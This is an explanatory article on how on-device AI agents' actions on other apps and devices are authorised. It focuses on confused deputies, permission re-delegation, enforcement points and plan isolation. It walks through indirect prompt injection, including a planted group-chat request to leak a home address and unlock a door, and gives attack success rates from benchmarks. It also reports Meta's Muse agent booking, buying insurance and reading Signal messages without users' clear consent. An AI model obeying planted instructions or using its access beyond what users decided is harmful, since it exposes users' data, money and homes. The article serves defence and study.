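# Authorising what on-device AI agents do to other apps and to physical devices

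## How an agent's output becomes an action on a device

An on-device AI agent is software on a phone or another edge device, such as a car's computer or a home robot, that uses a model's output to choose actions and carry them out. Whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to read, an agent passes the text to a program that sends a message, orders a ride or unlocks a door. Both large phone platforms now ship such agents. Google's assistant Gemini can operate other apps on recent Pixel and Samsung phones. It began with six apps in March 2026, and Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found 114 on the list for the stable Android release on 12 November, though some did not work yet. Apple's counterpart is Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant in iOS 27, which sends messages and archives files in Apple's own apps. According to ETV Bharat's *Apple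 Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026), Apple gave all outside developers a preview of the tools for connecting their apps to Siri AI in November 2026, and customers are due to get the resulting features some months later.

Authorisation is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that an action or a defined set of actions may proceed. When a person uses a phone by hand, the decision and the act nearly always coincide, since whoever presses Send has decided to send. With an agent, the user states a goal, a model picks the steps, and the operating system receives instructions from an app, so the user may not have decided on each step. Whether anyone entitled to decide approved a particular step, and which component could have held it back until they did, depends on the path the instruction takes through the device.

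### From a request to an effect

Suppose a user on his way home asks his phone to read a group chat and tell Ana when he will be home. Products already offer something close to this. MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27* (2026) lists Apple's examples, which include getting directions home and sending the arrival time in the Messages app. Business Today's *iOS 27 Siri gets smarter* describes Siri taking the time and place of a dinner from an on-screen group chat and presenting a calendar entry for the user to confirm.

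The request first reaches the agent app, the program the user is talking to. The app combines the request with its developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and passes them to the model as one input. The model replies with either a sentence for the user or a structured description of the next step. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical form of this description as an action type and a target, such as "tap" and "element 3", or "text" and the characters to type. The description is a proposed action, meaning a concrete operation, with its target and parameters, that has not yet taken effect outside the agent.

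The agent app then parses the reply and issues a command to the operating system. If the operating system accepts the command, it passes the command to the target app, which is the app whose data or functions the action would use. Here the target is the messaging app, which sends the text to Ana's phone.

Most tasks take several such rounds. Here the agent has to read the chat before it can write to Ana, so the first proposed action is a read, and the messages it returns become part of the model's next input. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that run on a PC and control a phone. They describe the cycle in seven steps: take the user's task, request a screenshot, fetch it, send it to the model, receive a decision, execute it, and start again from the new screen. The cycle ends when the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. One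 sentence from the user can therefore lead to a long series of proposed actions, and from the second round on, the model chooses each one based partly on text that somebody else may have written.

### Sandboxes, calls and permissions

A model's output cannot act directly on the messaging app because the operating system keeps apps apart. Google's *Application Sandbox* explains that Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, a running program with its own share of memory. By default, an app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits beneath all app code, so they apply whatever language an app is written in. On a properly configured device, an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to escape the sandbox. Google has since added further layers, including a filter on the requests an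 app may make of the kernel (Android 8.0) and a separate set of mandatory access rules for each ordinary app built for Android 9 or later.

The agent app runs in a sandbox too. To affect another app, it needs an inter-process call, which is a request that the operating system carries from one process to another. Android has several kinds. An intent describes an operation, such as "open this document", and the system finds an app that can handle it. A content provider gives other apps structured access to selected data. A service lets one process call functions in another. According to Google's developer reference, when an agent calls a function that an app has offered to agents, the system wakes the target app and connects to a service inside it, which the developer protects with a permission. This type of permission allows only the system to connect, so the agent must go through the system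 to reach the function.

A permission is a standing right, recorded by the operating system, for an app to use a class of functions or data. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes the main types by when and how an app obtains them:

- Install-time permissions come automatically with installation. Most cover low-risk functions. A subtype, the signature permission, goes only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defines it.
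- Run-time permissions cover more sensitive matters, such as location, contacts and the microphone. The app must ask while it is running, and the user sees a dialog with the options to allow or deny.
- Special permissions guard particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps. The user can switch many of them on or off on a separate settings page.

Before Android 6.0, users granted sensitive permissions at installation too. Google then moved these requests to run time, which is closer to the moment of use, but the permissions are still broad. One dialog can cover related permissions, so a user may grant sending and receiving text messages together, and the permission to send covers text messages in general. The permission record has no field for Ana, the wording or the user's reason.

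### The routes an action can take

A route is the technical path an action takes to reach its target. Agents on phones have at least six routes, which differ considerably in how much of the action's meaning is visible along the way.

The tidiest route is a function that the target app deliberately exposes. On Android, a developer declares a function such as "Send Message", the operating system indexes it, and the agent selects it and fills in the parameters (Google, *Overview of AppFunctions*). According to Apple (2026), its equivalent, App Intents, connects apps to Siri AI's app actions, understanding of personal context and awareness of what is on the screen. An instruction sent this way has labelled parts, such as a recipient and a text, which a program placed between the agent and the app could read.

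Many apps expose no such functions, so the agent uses UI automation, in which it reads the app's screen and sends simulated taps and text. Android's framework for this is Computer Control, which McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, presented as a way for agents to use apps whose developers have done nothing to support them. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, describes asking Gemini for rides to the airport and watching it go through the Uber app in the order a person would, then report the fares. With UI automation, the target app receives a touch at some point on the display, and whether that touch sends a message or deletes one depends on what the app was showing at that instant.

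Accessibility services are an older way to get similar power. Android built them for tools such as screen readers, and they give an app a tree of everything on the screen, including the text and each button's description, position and available actions. A service that the user has switched on can also press those buttons. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agent developers favour the tree because it is cheaper and more reliable than screenshots alone. The tree can also contain text that the app never displays to the user.

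Notification access is narrower, but it still lets an app read other apps' notifications. On Android, the app can also trigger the controls attached to them, including the quick-reply field of a chat message. An agent could therefore read part of the group chat and reply without opening the messaging app.

A link or intent can open another app at a specific screen, such as a new message with the recipient and text filled in. This is the least risky route because the user usually still has to press Send. If several apps can handle the same link, Android can let the user choose among them, and Google's compatibility rules forbid manufacturers from disabling that menu to favour their own apps.

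The last way an agent can act is by sending a command to a connected device. A phone may communicate with a door lock over Bluetooth, the home network or the manufacturer's servers. Android restricts connections to paired devices, so an app may need a permission to connect, but the lock's own electronics move the bolt. An agent could also unlock the door by calling a function in the lock maker's app or by tapping the button in that app. Because the same effect may be reachable by several routes, a check on one route does not cover the others.

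### Where the model runs and where the action lands

"On-device" is a promise about data, and only when it describes the model, though people often take it as a promise of safety. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes a small model that runs on the phone without a network connection and without sending data to the cloud. Google states that AICore, the system component that hosts the model, has no direct internet access, is closed to most other software on the phone, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing a request. These are real protections for a user who wants a private chat summarised.

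Running a model locally does not limit what happens to its output. The model's reply goes back to the app that requested it, and that app can act on the reply with whatever permissions it holds. If a local model proposes texting the user's home address to a stranger and the agent app complies, the address leaves the phone even though the inference ran on the device.

The reverse arrangement is common. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues examined, the screenshot goes to a model service and the resulting tap is carried out on the phone. Gemini's screen automation runs in what Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* calls an on-device virtual phone environment. Yet Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* describes a notice, found in a test version of the Google app, warning that trained reviewers look at screenshots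 of the automated apps if the Keep Activity setting is on. An action such as placing an order can even bypass the app on the phone. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* invites developers to let agents call their servers directly.

Authorisation depends on what can happen as a result of the model reading the chat, which is determined by the agent app's permissions and the routes it can act through. This looks much the same for a local model as for a remote one. The model's location determines who might see the chat.

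### Instructions hidden in content

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in content the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most discussion of prompt injection still assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an attacker can work remotely by planting prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties, namely a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for the user, and an outside source the agent consults. The source has no legitimate authority to direct the agent, but its text influences what the agent does.

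The weakness arises because the model receives the user's request and the chat messages as natural language in the same sequence, with nothing that reliably separates what the user wants from what somebody else has written. An attacker who can post in the chat can exploit this without access to the phone, the agent app or the model.

Deivasigamani and colleagues tested whether instructions planted on an Android phone could redirect an agent, using two agent frameworks and two openly available models. They put the instructions in ordinary places, including a notification, a calendar entry and the notes field of a contact named "Mom", and gave the agent a harmless task that would make it read them. In most of the tests, the planted instruction was to open the phone's settings, look up the build number and include it in the answer. The attack succeeded in about four out of five trials with the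 most vulnerable combination of framework and model, and in roughly one in seven with the least vulnerable. The team built the tests itself and did not include Gemini or Siri, so the rates do not carry over to those products. Google does acknowledge the same problem on its help page for screen automation, which warns that malicious text in an app might trick the agent into changing a delivery address or sending messages through the app's chat.

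### Three proposed actions

Now suppose the group chat contains a request to any AI assistant reading it, mixed in with the messages about dinner. The request is to send the home address to a certain number and unlock the front door. The agent reads the chat, as the user asked, and proposes three actions.

| Proposed action | Target | Parameters | Origin of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the arrival time | Messaging app | Ana's number, the time | The user |
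| Send the home address | Messaging app | An unknown number, the address | A message in the chat |
| Unlock the front door | The lock, directly or through its maker's app | The front door, now | A message in the chat |

The first is probably authorised, but only if the agent resolves "Ana" to the person the user meant, the text contains the arrival time and nothing he would not expect, and the number is hers. If somebody in the chat has written that Ana has a new number and the agent uses it, the user's request no longer plainly covers the message, even though he asked for a message to Ana.

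The second requires the user to have decided that this address may go to this number. The user did not decide that by asking the agent to read the chat or by allowing the agent app to send texts. If the agent sends the address anyway, it is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. The action could still be authorised even though the idea came from the chat, if the user agreed to it. For example, the number might belong to a cousin who is bringing the dessert, and the user might agree to share the address if asked.

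Unlocking the door needs the same kind of decision, made by someone with a right over that lock, who may not be the user. The decision must also be specific to this door at this moment, since a person who would unlock it while standing on the step may not want it unlocked when they are half an hour away. A mistake is harder to repair, because locking the door again does not remove anyone who has already walked in.

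Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that an agent should carry out only actions that are necessary for the user's original request. This rule correctly allows the message to Ana and rejects the other two actions. But some component has to judge what is necessary, and if that component is the model that has just read the chat, the attacker's text can influence its judgement. The rule also depends on the request being narrow. If the user had said "read the chat and sort out whatever they need", sending the address might well count as necessary, and a check that compared the action with the request would have little basis for a decision.

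## Why holding a permission does not authorise an action

Suppose the agent app that reads the group chat has permission to send text messages and to connect to the door lock. Android would then accept all three proposed actions, even though the user asked for only one, because the app has the permission each call requires. This gap between what a program may do and what somebody has decided it should do existed before phones. A program that acts within its permissions but without such a decision is usually called a confused deputy, a name that comes from a story about a compiler.

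### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare's programmers gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

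No check failed, because the compiler did have the right to write in that directory. It had been given that right to write statistics, but it used it for a customer who had no such right. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler had no way to specify which of the two a particular write should use.

He also points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Something similar can happen to an agent. If an agent can only summarise chats, a planted request for the home address can do little more than spoil the summary. With the same model, the agent becomes dangerous once its developer adds permission to send messages.

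Hardy rejects having the compiler refuse certain file names, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and because someone with legitimate access might want output in that directory. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposes using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would keep a separate capability for the statistics file and would never open a file by name.

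For the phone, this would mean that the agent receives the user's request together with a capability to message only Ana. This helps only if the agent has no broader capability. An agent that also has a capability to message anyone can still use that capability after reading the chat.

### Permission re-delegation

The problem returned in a new form on phones, where each app has its own permissions and apps can send each other requests. Felt, Wang and colleagues named this form in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). Permission re-delegation occurs when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it, even though the user approved access only for the first app.

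In Android 2.2, pressing the button for Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking in the Settings app sent a message to another part of the app, which switched the function on or off. That part accepted the same message from any app on the phone, so an app with no permissions could also operate the switches. Researchers surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 (37%) held permissions and exposed at least one unprotected background component, which put them at risk but did not prove them vulnerable. The researchers also built working attacks on 5 of the 16 apps that came with the phone, using 15 vulnerabilities. None of the attacks gave the user any visible sign.

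Felt and colleagues proposed a remedy called IPC Inspection, after inter-process communication. When a requesting app R sends a message to a deputy D, the operating system reduces D's permissions to those that both apps hold:

P′(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

Here P(D) and P(R) are the permissions the two apps held before the message, and P′(D) is D's permissions afterwards. If R may read contacts, and D may read contacts and send texts, D can no longer send texts while it handles R's request. The reduction carries over to any further app that D contacts. To avoid disturbing the user, the system starts a separate copy of D for the request, and the copy on the screen keeps its full permissions. The team's Android prototype stopped all the attacks they had found.

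The rule would not stop the message in the group chat, because the agent requests the chat itself and the planted text arrives in the reply. Felt and colleagues deliberately exempted replies, since otherwise an app with many permissions would lose most of them whenever it accepted a reply from an app with few. They acknowledged that an attack could arrive in a reply but thought this uncommon. For an agent, replies are the normal route of attack, because its work consists largely of reading what other apps return.

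Extending the rule to replies would not help much either, because it compares the permissions of apps. The messaging app that delivers the planted text is legitimate and may hold many permissions, and the person who wrote the text has no entry in Android's records.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on its own read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the program making the call, but it cannot detect that an email caused the call.

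Some authors define the confused deputy more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term only when the user giving the commands lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks a company's agent for everybody's salary. Texting the home address to a stranger would not count under that definition, because the user is free to send his address to anyone. The broader definition covers it because whoever wrote the chat message has no right to make the phone send anything.

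### Three premises

The argument that a permission does not amount to an authorisation can be set out as follows:

- An agent holds authority over many apps.
- Content that outsiders have written can shape which actions it chooses.
- The operating system checks which app is calling and has no record of whose wish the call serves.

If these are all true, the operating system will sometimes accept a call that serves an outsider, so its accepting a call does not prove that the user authorised it.

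How much authority an agent holds depends on the product. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch between mobile permissions, which belong to an app and persist, and an agent's needs, which change with each task. In its example, a user asks an agent to register for an app and fetch the verification code from his email. The task requires reading one message, but the agent can also send mail, and in a demonstration, an instruction planted in the verification email led it to forward private messages. A prototype that derived temporary permissions from the user's request blocked the forwarding and let the registration go ahead. This was one scenario on an emulator, so it illustrates the mismatch but gives little evidence of how the prototype would handle ordinary use.

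An agent's permission to call a function does not show that the user wanted a particular call. Limiting the agent to a few functions gives it far less authority and reduces the damage it can do, but an agent that can only send texts can still send the wrong text to the wrong person.

A permission is a record of the user's wishes, and an authorisation can cover a whole set of actions, so I think that for many ordinary apps every call within the permission is authorised. Somebody who gives a calendar app access to the calendar has surely authorised it to save the appointment they have just typed in. This works because the person can tell fairly well what the app will do with the access, and usually presses a button each time. With an agent, the permission dialog names a class of functions, such as text messaging, and the model will choose among them after reading messages that nobody has written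 yet. The user has decided that this app may send texts, but it is hard to see how they could have decided which ones.

That leaves the influence of outsiders, which researchers can measure.

### Tests on phone agents

*From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) tested 11 kinds of attack on nine agents, of which five were research frameworks and four were unnamed commercial agents. The study assumed that the attacker had a harmless-looking app on the victim's phone, which is more access than a stranger in a group chat would have. An average of 6.3 attacks worked per agent, and every agent was vulnerable to several.

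The tests closest to the group chat used text displayed on the screen. This text redirected all five research frameworks, each in between 2 and 10 of 10 trials. Three of the four commercial agents resisted it every time. The fourth was redirected in 8 of 10 trials when it worked from screenshots, but never when it read the screen's underlying structure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents follow more constrained logic and rely less on the model. That rigidity had a drawback, as all four, including the three that had resisted the planted text, were deceived by an app or a link that impersonated the real one. In one scenario, the impostor could receive the start and end of a journey, including the user's home address.

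A benchmark from later that year, *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), focused on interruptions. It ran 110 cases on an Android emulator, 75 of which showed the agent a deceptive pop-up or text message while it was working. Excluding cases in which the agent failed through its own incompetence, attacks fully or partly succeeded 16.4% of the time against GPT-5 and between 40% and 56% of the time against the ten other combinations of model and framework. However, in 24 of the 110 cases the harmful request came from the agent's own user, which doesn't test interruptions, and a language model judged the outcomes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

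Another weakness of tests like these is that they put a prepared attack in a fixed place. If an agent takes a different path through the apps, it never meets the attack, and the test records the agent as safe. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent missed the prepared text in 22.9% of tasks when an expert had chosen where to put it. Its testing system therefore observes an agent's path and adapts the position and wording of the attack. It has 83 cases across 12 apps. In 44 of them, the attack is text in ordinary content such as an email. In the other 39, it is a false dialog inside a modified app that the user is assumed to have installed.

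| Agent | Attacks succeeding with fixed templates | Attacks succeeding with adaptive testing | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 85.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller model to locate screen elements | 8.0% | 86.3% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B, a small open model for use on devices | 34.5% | 85.1% | 26.5% |

The difference between 7% and 85% reflects how well the attack text suited the situation and how many attempts the tester had, up to 15 rounds per task. It does not come from agents missing the text, since both kinds of attack appeared at the same points in the task. Tested only with the fixed templates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have seemed fairly resistant. The template results also suggest that the small model, the kind that could run entirely on a phone, is much easier to mislead with crude attacks, though it did no worse than the others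 against adaptive ones.

I would not read the 85% as the risk to someone using such an agent today. Jin and colleagues worked on an emulator and could watch the agent's runs, which a stranger posting in a chat cannot do. The stranger could rehearse on their own phone, but would have to guess what the victim's apps contain and what the victim will ask for. Attacks that used only text in ordinary content succeeded somewhat less often, in 78% to 82% of cases. Some cases also counted an attack as successful if the agent failed to finish its task, which often happens without an attack. But attacks that aimed to leak data or make an unauthorised change still succeeded in 85% to 92% of cases.

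Those attacks can be hard to notice afterwards. After such an attack had succeeded, Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 68% of the tasks it could normally complete. In the group chat, Ana would get her message, and the user would have little reason to check whether anyone else had got one.

### Better models and injection detectors

A better model may be the answer, and there is some evidence for this. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was misled 16% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o in the same framework. Wu and colleagues added checks to one of the research frameworks that compared its actions more strictly with the screen and the user's instructions. On-screen text then misled the agent in 2 of 10 trials, down from 10 of 10.

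But most of this improvement is against attacks that do not adapt to the defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested recent models against attackers that do adapt. The most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget tested. It was also the strongest attacker in these tests, so a better model can help attackers too.

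More deliberation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues added a step in which the agent reflects on its actions, the attack success rate fell by six or seven percentage points for two OpenAI models. Turning on explicit reasoning left the rate unchanged at 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised it from 55% to 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An injection detector is a separate program, often another model, that examines incoming text and flags instructions aimed at the agent. Detectors and related defences are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses two related defences: spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model, and self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own behaviour. Their designers had generally tested them on a fixed set of handwritten attacks, and adaptive attacks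 can overcome them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. Successful attacks can look authentic, too. Jin and colleagues asked ten people to rate the authenticity of a sample of their successful planted texts, and the average rating was 4.3 out of 5.

Even small failure rates matter at the scale of a phone platform, because sending a message costs an attacker almost nothing. Suppose an agent runs on ten million phones, one user in a thousand receives a planted instruction on a given day, and the defences stop 99% of them. A hundred attacks a day would still succeed. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were quite different.

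I think there is also a more basic problem, which better accuracy would not remove. A detector classifies text, and the text does not show whether the user agreed. "Please send the address to this number" could come from the cousin with the dessert or from a burglar, so a detector cannot stop the burglar without also obstructing the cousin. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the message and what the user has decided about that person, and neither is in the sentence.

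Detectors and robust models are still useful. Cutting the number of successful attacks by a factor of ten would be well worth doing, and it would leave fewer for other safeguards to stop. Some designs also try to limit what untrusted content can influence by fixing the plan before the model reads any of it. But a low estimated probability that an outsider caused an action does not mean that anybody decided to authorise it.

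### Mistakes without an attacker

Even if prompt injection were completely solved, agents would still do things that nobody authorised, because they make mistakes. With no attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 45% of the tasks in Jin and colleagues' tests. A failed task is often harmless, since an agent that gets stuck on a menu has usually changed nothing, but sometimes the agent completes the wrong action.

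Some of the examples come from inside Meta, whose agent Muse has had more than 10 million downloads since its launch in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes an employee's report that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. In UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, another tester said Muse had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of an earlier rate of $200. Neither account involves an attacker, though both are employees' own accounts of a product they were testing, and Meta says staff have different versions from the public.

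So the argument holds even without its premise about outsiders, because an agent's choice can differ from the user's decision for any reason and the operating system will still accept the call. Outsiders make the problem worse because they choose which error the agent makes. An agent that errs at random is unlikely to send the user's home address to a burglar.

### Muse and the Signal messages

The best-documented case of an agent stretching its permissions also involves Muse. A Meta employee reported that it had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had default access to notifications on Android phones.

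Reuters described the incident to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to see whether they could reproduce the access. Shivam, in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, dates the resulting report to 18 November. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems:

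- On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to read notifications and took the text of the messages from there.
- On an Apple laptop, it used accessibility permissions and screenshots to open Signal and extract the text of conversations on the screen.
- On an iPhone, the same requests were blocked.

On Android and the laptop, Muse bypassed Connector, Meta's own tool for linking apps to the agent, and used permissions it had received during setup. It did not break Signal's encryption. As Shivam explains, the encryption protects a message between devices, and the receiving phone has to decrypt it before anyone can read it. A notification can therefore contain the message in plain text.

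Meta's spokesperson called the reported examples isolated incidents and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. He attributed many of the reports about mixed-up accounts to hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the information, and said Meta had already addressed them. Google similarly said that an app can read Android notifications only after the user deliberately allows it.

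These replies establish that Muse had permission, which the tests never put in doubt. They have some merit, because notification access plainly includes notifications from Signal, and a careful user could have worked that out. But Meta also tells users that they have full control over which apps they connect, so a user who had never connected Signal could reasonably conclude that Muse would leave it alone. We cannot tell from the permission given at setup which understanding the user had, and Muse behaved as though it could use that permission for anything it technically allowed.

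In response, Apple split the Mac permission involved into two in a test version of macOS and gave users more information, though Shivam notes that permissions granted before the update stay in effect. Signal also began restricting AI assistants' access to its screen, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The case concerns reading messages and does not prove that Muse sends unwanted ones. The Straits Times describes no instance of Muse sending or deleting anything in Signal. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so their experiment shows what the permissions made possible, but not how often Muse reads messages unprompted. The only evidence of unprompted reading is the employee's report.

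The same permissions can let an agent both read and act. Notification access on Android also covers the quick-reply field, and accessibility permissions on a Mac let software operate another app's controls. An agent that had read the sister's message might not need further permission from the operating system to answer it. Whether it replied would depend on the model, the agent app and any checks that Meta had built in.

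On the iPhone, Muse was asked to read Signal and could not, so the outcome did not depend on Muse making a good choice. This protects users who don't want Muse to read their messages, but it also blocks users who do, including the testers who made the request.

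## Where a check can sit and what it must cover

The block that stopped Muse on the iPhone lay outside the agent. An enforcement point is a component that can hold back an action until it is authorised. It can sit in several places, from the agent's own code to the electronics in the door lock. These places differ in how easily an attacker can get past a check there and in how much information is available there about what an action would do.

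### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for such a component since the 1970s. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a resource and refuses the attempts that a policy does not allow. The usual citation for the idea is a report for the US Air Force, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes it, and CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the entry, which sets three conditions:

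- The monitor runs on every access, so no path to the resource avoids it.
- It is tamper-proof, so an attacker cannot alter it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without this, nobody could establish that it meets the other two conditions.

The requirement that a check run on every access is called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as one of eight design principles. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a page of extracts from the paper, gives the rule as "Every access to every object must be checked". According to the same extracts, even systems built with security in mind tend to contain flaws that allow the intended restrictions to be bypassed.

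The way to test complete mediation for an agent is to list the routes to a given effect. An agent can send a message to Ana by at least six routes, including calls to the messaging company's servers, and a check on exposed functions covers only one of them.

A check that runs every time is not enough. Android's permission check comes close to complete mediation of calls between apps, but it tests only whether the calling app holds a permission. In Hardy's story, the operating system correctly found that the compiler had access to the billing file. A monitor for agents has to run on every route and also test for the user's decision, and some places where it could sit have less of the information needed for that test.

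### Six places for a check

Two of the candidates, a hypervisor and a trusted execution environment (TEE), sit beneath the operating system. A hypervisor is a program that runs the operating system as its guest and controls the guest's access to memory and devices. A TEE is an area of the processor, isolated from the main operating system, that can hold keys and run small programs.

| Enforcement point | Information it has about the action | What can subvert it | Routes that miss it |
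|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The user's request, the plan, and the action with its parameters | Planted text, if a model makes the decision; any serious flaw in the agent app | Other apps and agents; code in the agent app that skips the check |
| Separate policy process | The proposed call and its parameters, plus any context the agent passes on | False context from the agent; a badly written policy; a compromised operating system | Anything the agent does without going through the process |
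| Target app | The complete effect within the app, such as the recipient and text | A flaw in the app; simulated taps that it cannot tell from the user's | The same effect through another app or the service's servers |
| Operating-system service | The calling app, the target app, and either labelled parameters or a tap position | A compromised kernel or system component | Calls from one company's servers to another's; commands from a different device |
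| Hypervisor or TEE | Memory and device traffic, or a description that software above it supplies | Flaws in its own code; attacks on the chip; a false description from above | Any action that needs neither its keys nor a device it controls |
| Receiving device | The final command and its own state, such as whether the door is closed | Stolen keys; flaws in the device's own software | Effects elsewhere, such as a message containing the home address |

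A check in the agent software has the most information about what the user asked for, but the weakest protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, four open agents that run on a user's own machine. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text processing would have no further boundary to cross. Some safeguards were only written guidance to the model, which later text can override.

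Size is also a problem. OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and within months had more than 100 entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical. Such a program is probably too large to analyse and test completely. Pirch and colleagues chose this class of agent because it has the broadest attack surface, so a phone maker's own assistant may do better.

Moving the check into a separate process removes the shared privileges. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys such designs. Progent compares each proposed call and its arguments with a policy. ToolFence also checks where sensitive argument values came from, which would help in the group chat, because the unknown number came from a message and not from the user. Such checks apply only to calls that pass through them. Zhou and Zhang point out that controls on processes and network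 requests can cover paths that these checks miss, but are only as precise as the translation of the policy into requests and objects.

That translation gets harder at lower levels of the system. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a function for sending email, whose recipient, subject and body have clear meanings, with a click at a pair of coordinates, which has no meaning apart from the screen. An operating-system service that receives a call to a "Send Message" function can check the recipient against an approval. If it receives a simulated tap, it must also determine which app was in front, which button was under the tap and what the text field contained. Some designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey get this information from a model of each app's screens, which has to be correct for every app and every update.

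A hypervisor has even less information for judging an action. An attacker who has taken over the operating system would also have to break the hypervisor, but the hypervisor handles memory pages and encrypted traffic, in which a message to Ana looks much like a message to anyone else. A TEE can sign an approval with a key that the operating system cannot read, but higher-level software normally supplies the text to sign.

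So lower layers are generally harder to subvert but have less information about purposes. The receiving device only partly fits this pattern, because an action's effect is clear there even though the decision behind it may not be. An unlock command unlocks the door, and every electronic route to the bolt ends at the lock's controller, so the controller is an excellent position for a reference monitor for this one effect. But it can receive exactly the same command when the user wants the door open and when a stranger in the chat does.

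Components below the agent have no information about the user's decision unless some other component passes it down. This suggests having a component near the user record the decision and a component near the effect block any action without that record. This arrangement fails if an attacker can pair a genuine decision with an action other than the one the user decided on.

### Plan isolation

Before an approval reaches another component, the agent itself can do a good deal to keep outsiders from choosing its actions. The most developed method is plan isolation, in which the agent fixes its steps before it reads any untrusted content. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter:

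- A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program containing every tool call the agent may make, and it never reads what the tools return.
- A quarantined model reads the returned content and can summarise it or extract a value from it. It has no tools.
- The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can apply a policy to the values in each call.

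For the group chat, the program might read the messages, have the quarantined model extract the arrival time, look up Ana's number in the contacts and send her the time. The planted request to unlock the door reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tool for unlocking anything. The program has no unlocking step either, so the door stays locked even if the quarantined model tries to follow the request.

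CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's calls stay within a plan determined only by trusted information. Unlike an injection detector, it does not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack does not help the attacker. Control-flow integrity does not protect the values that pass through the plan. If the user had asked the agent to text whoever was bringing dessert, the program would have to take the number from the chat, and an attacker could supply it. CaMeL's policies can address this, for example by refusing to send private data to anyone without a right to read it, but somebody has to write them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests with no policies.

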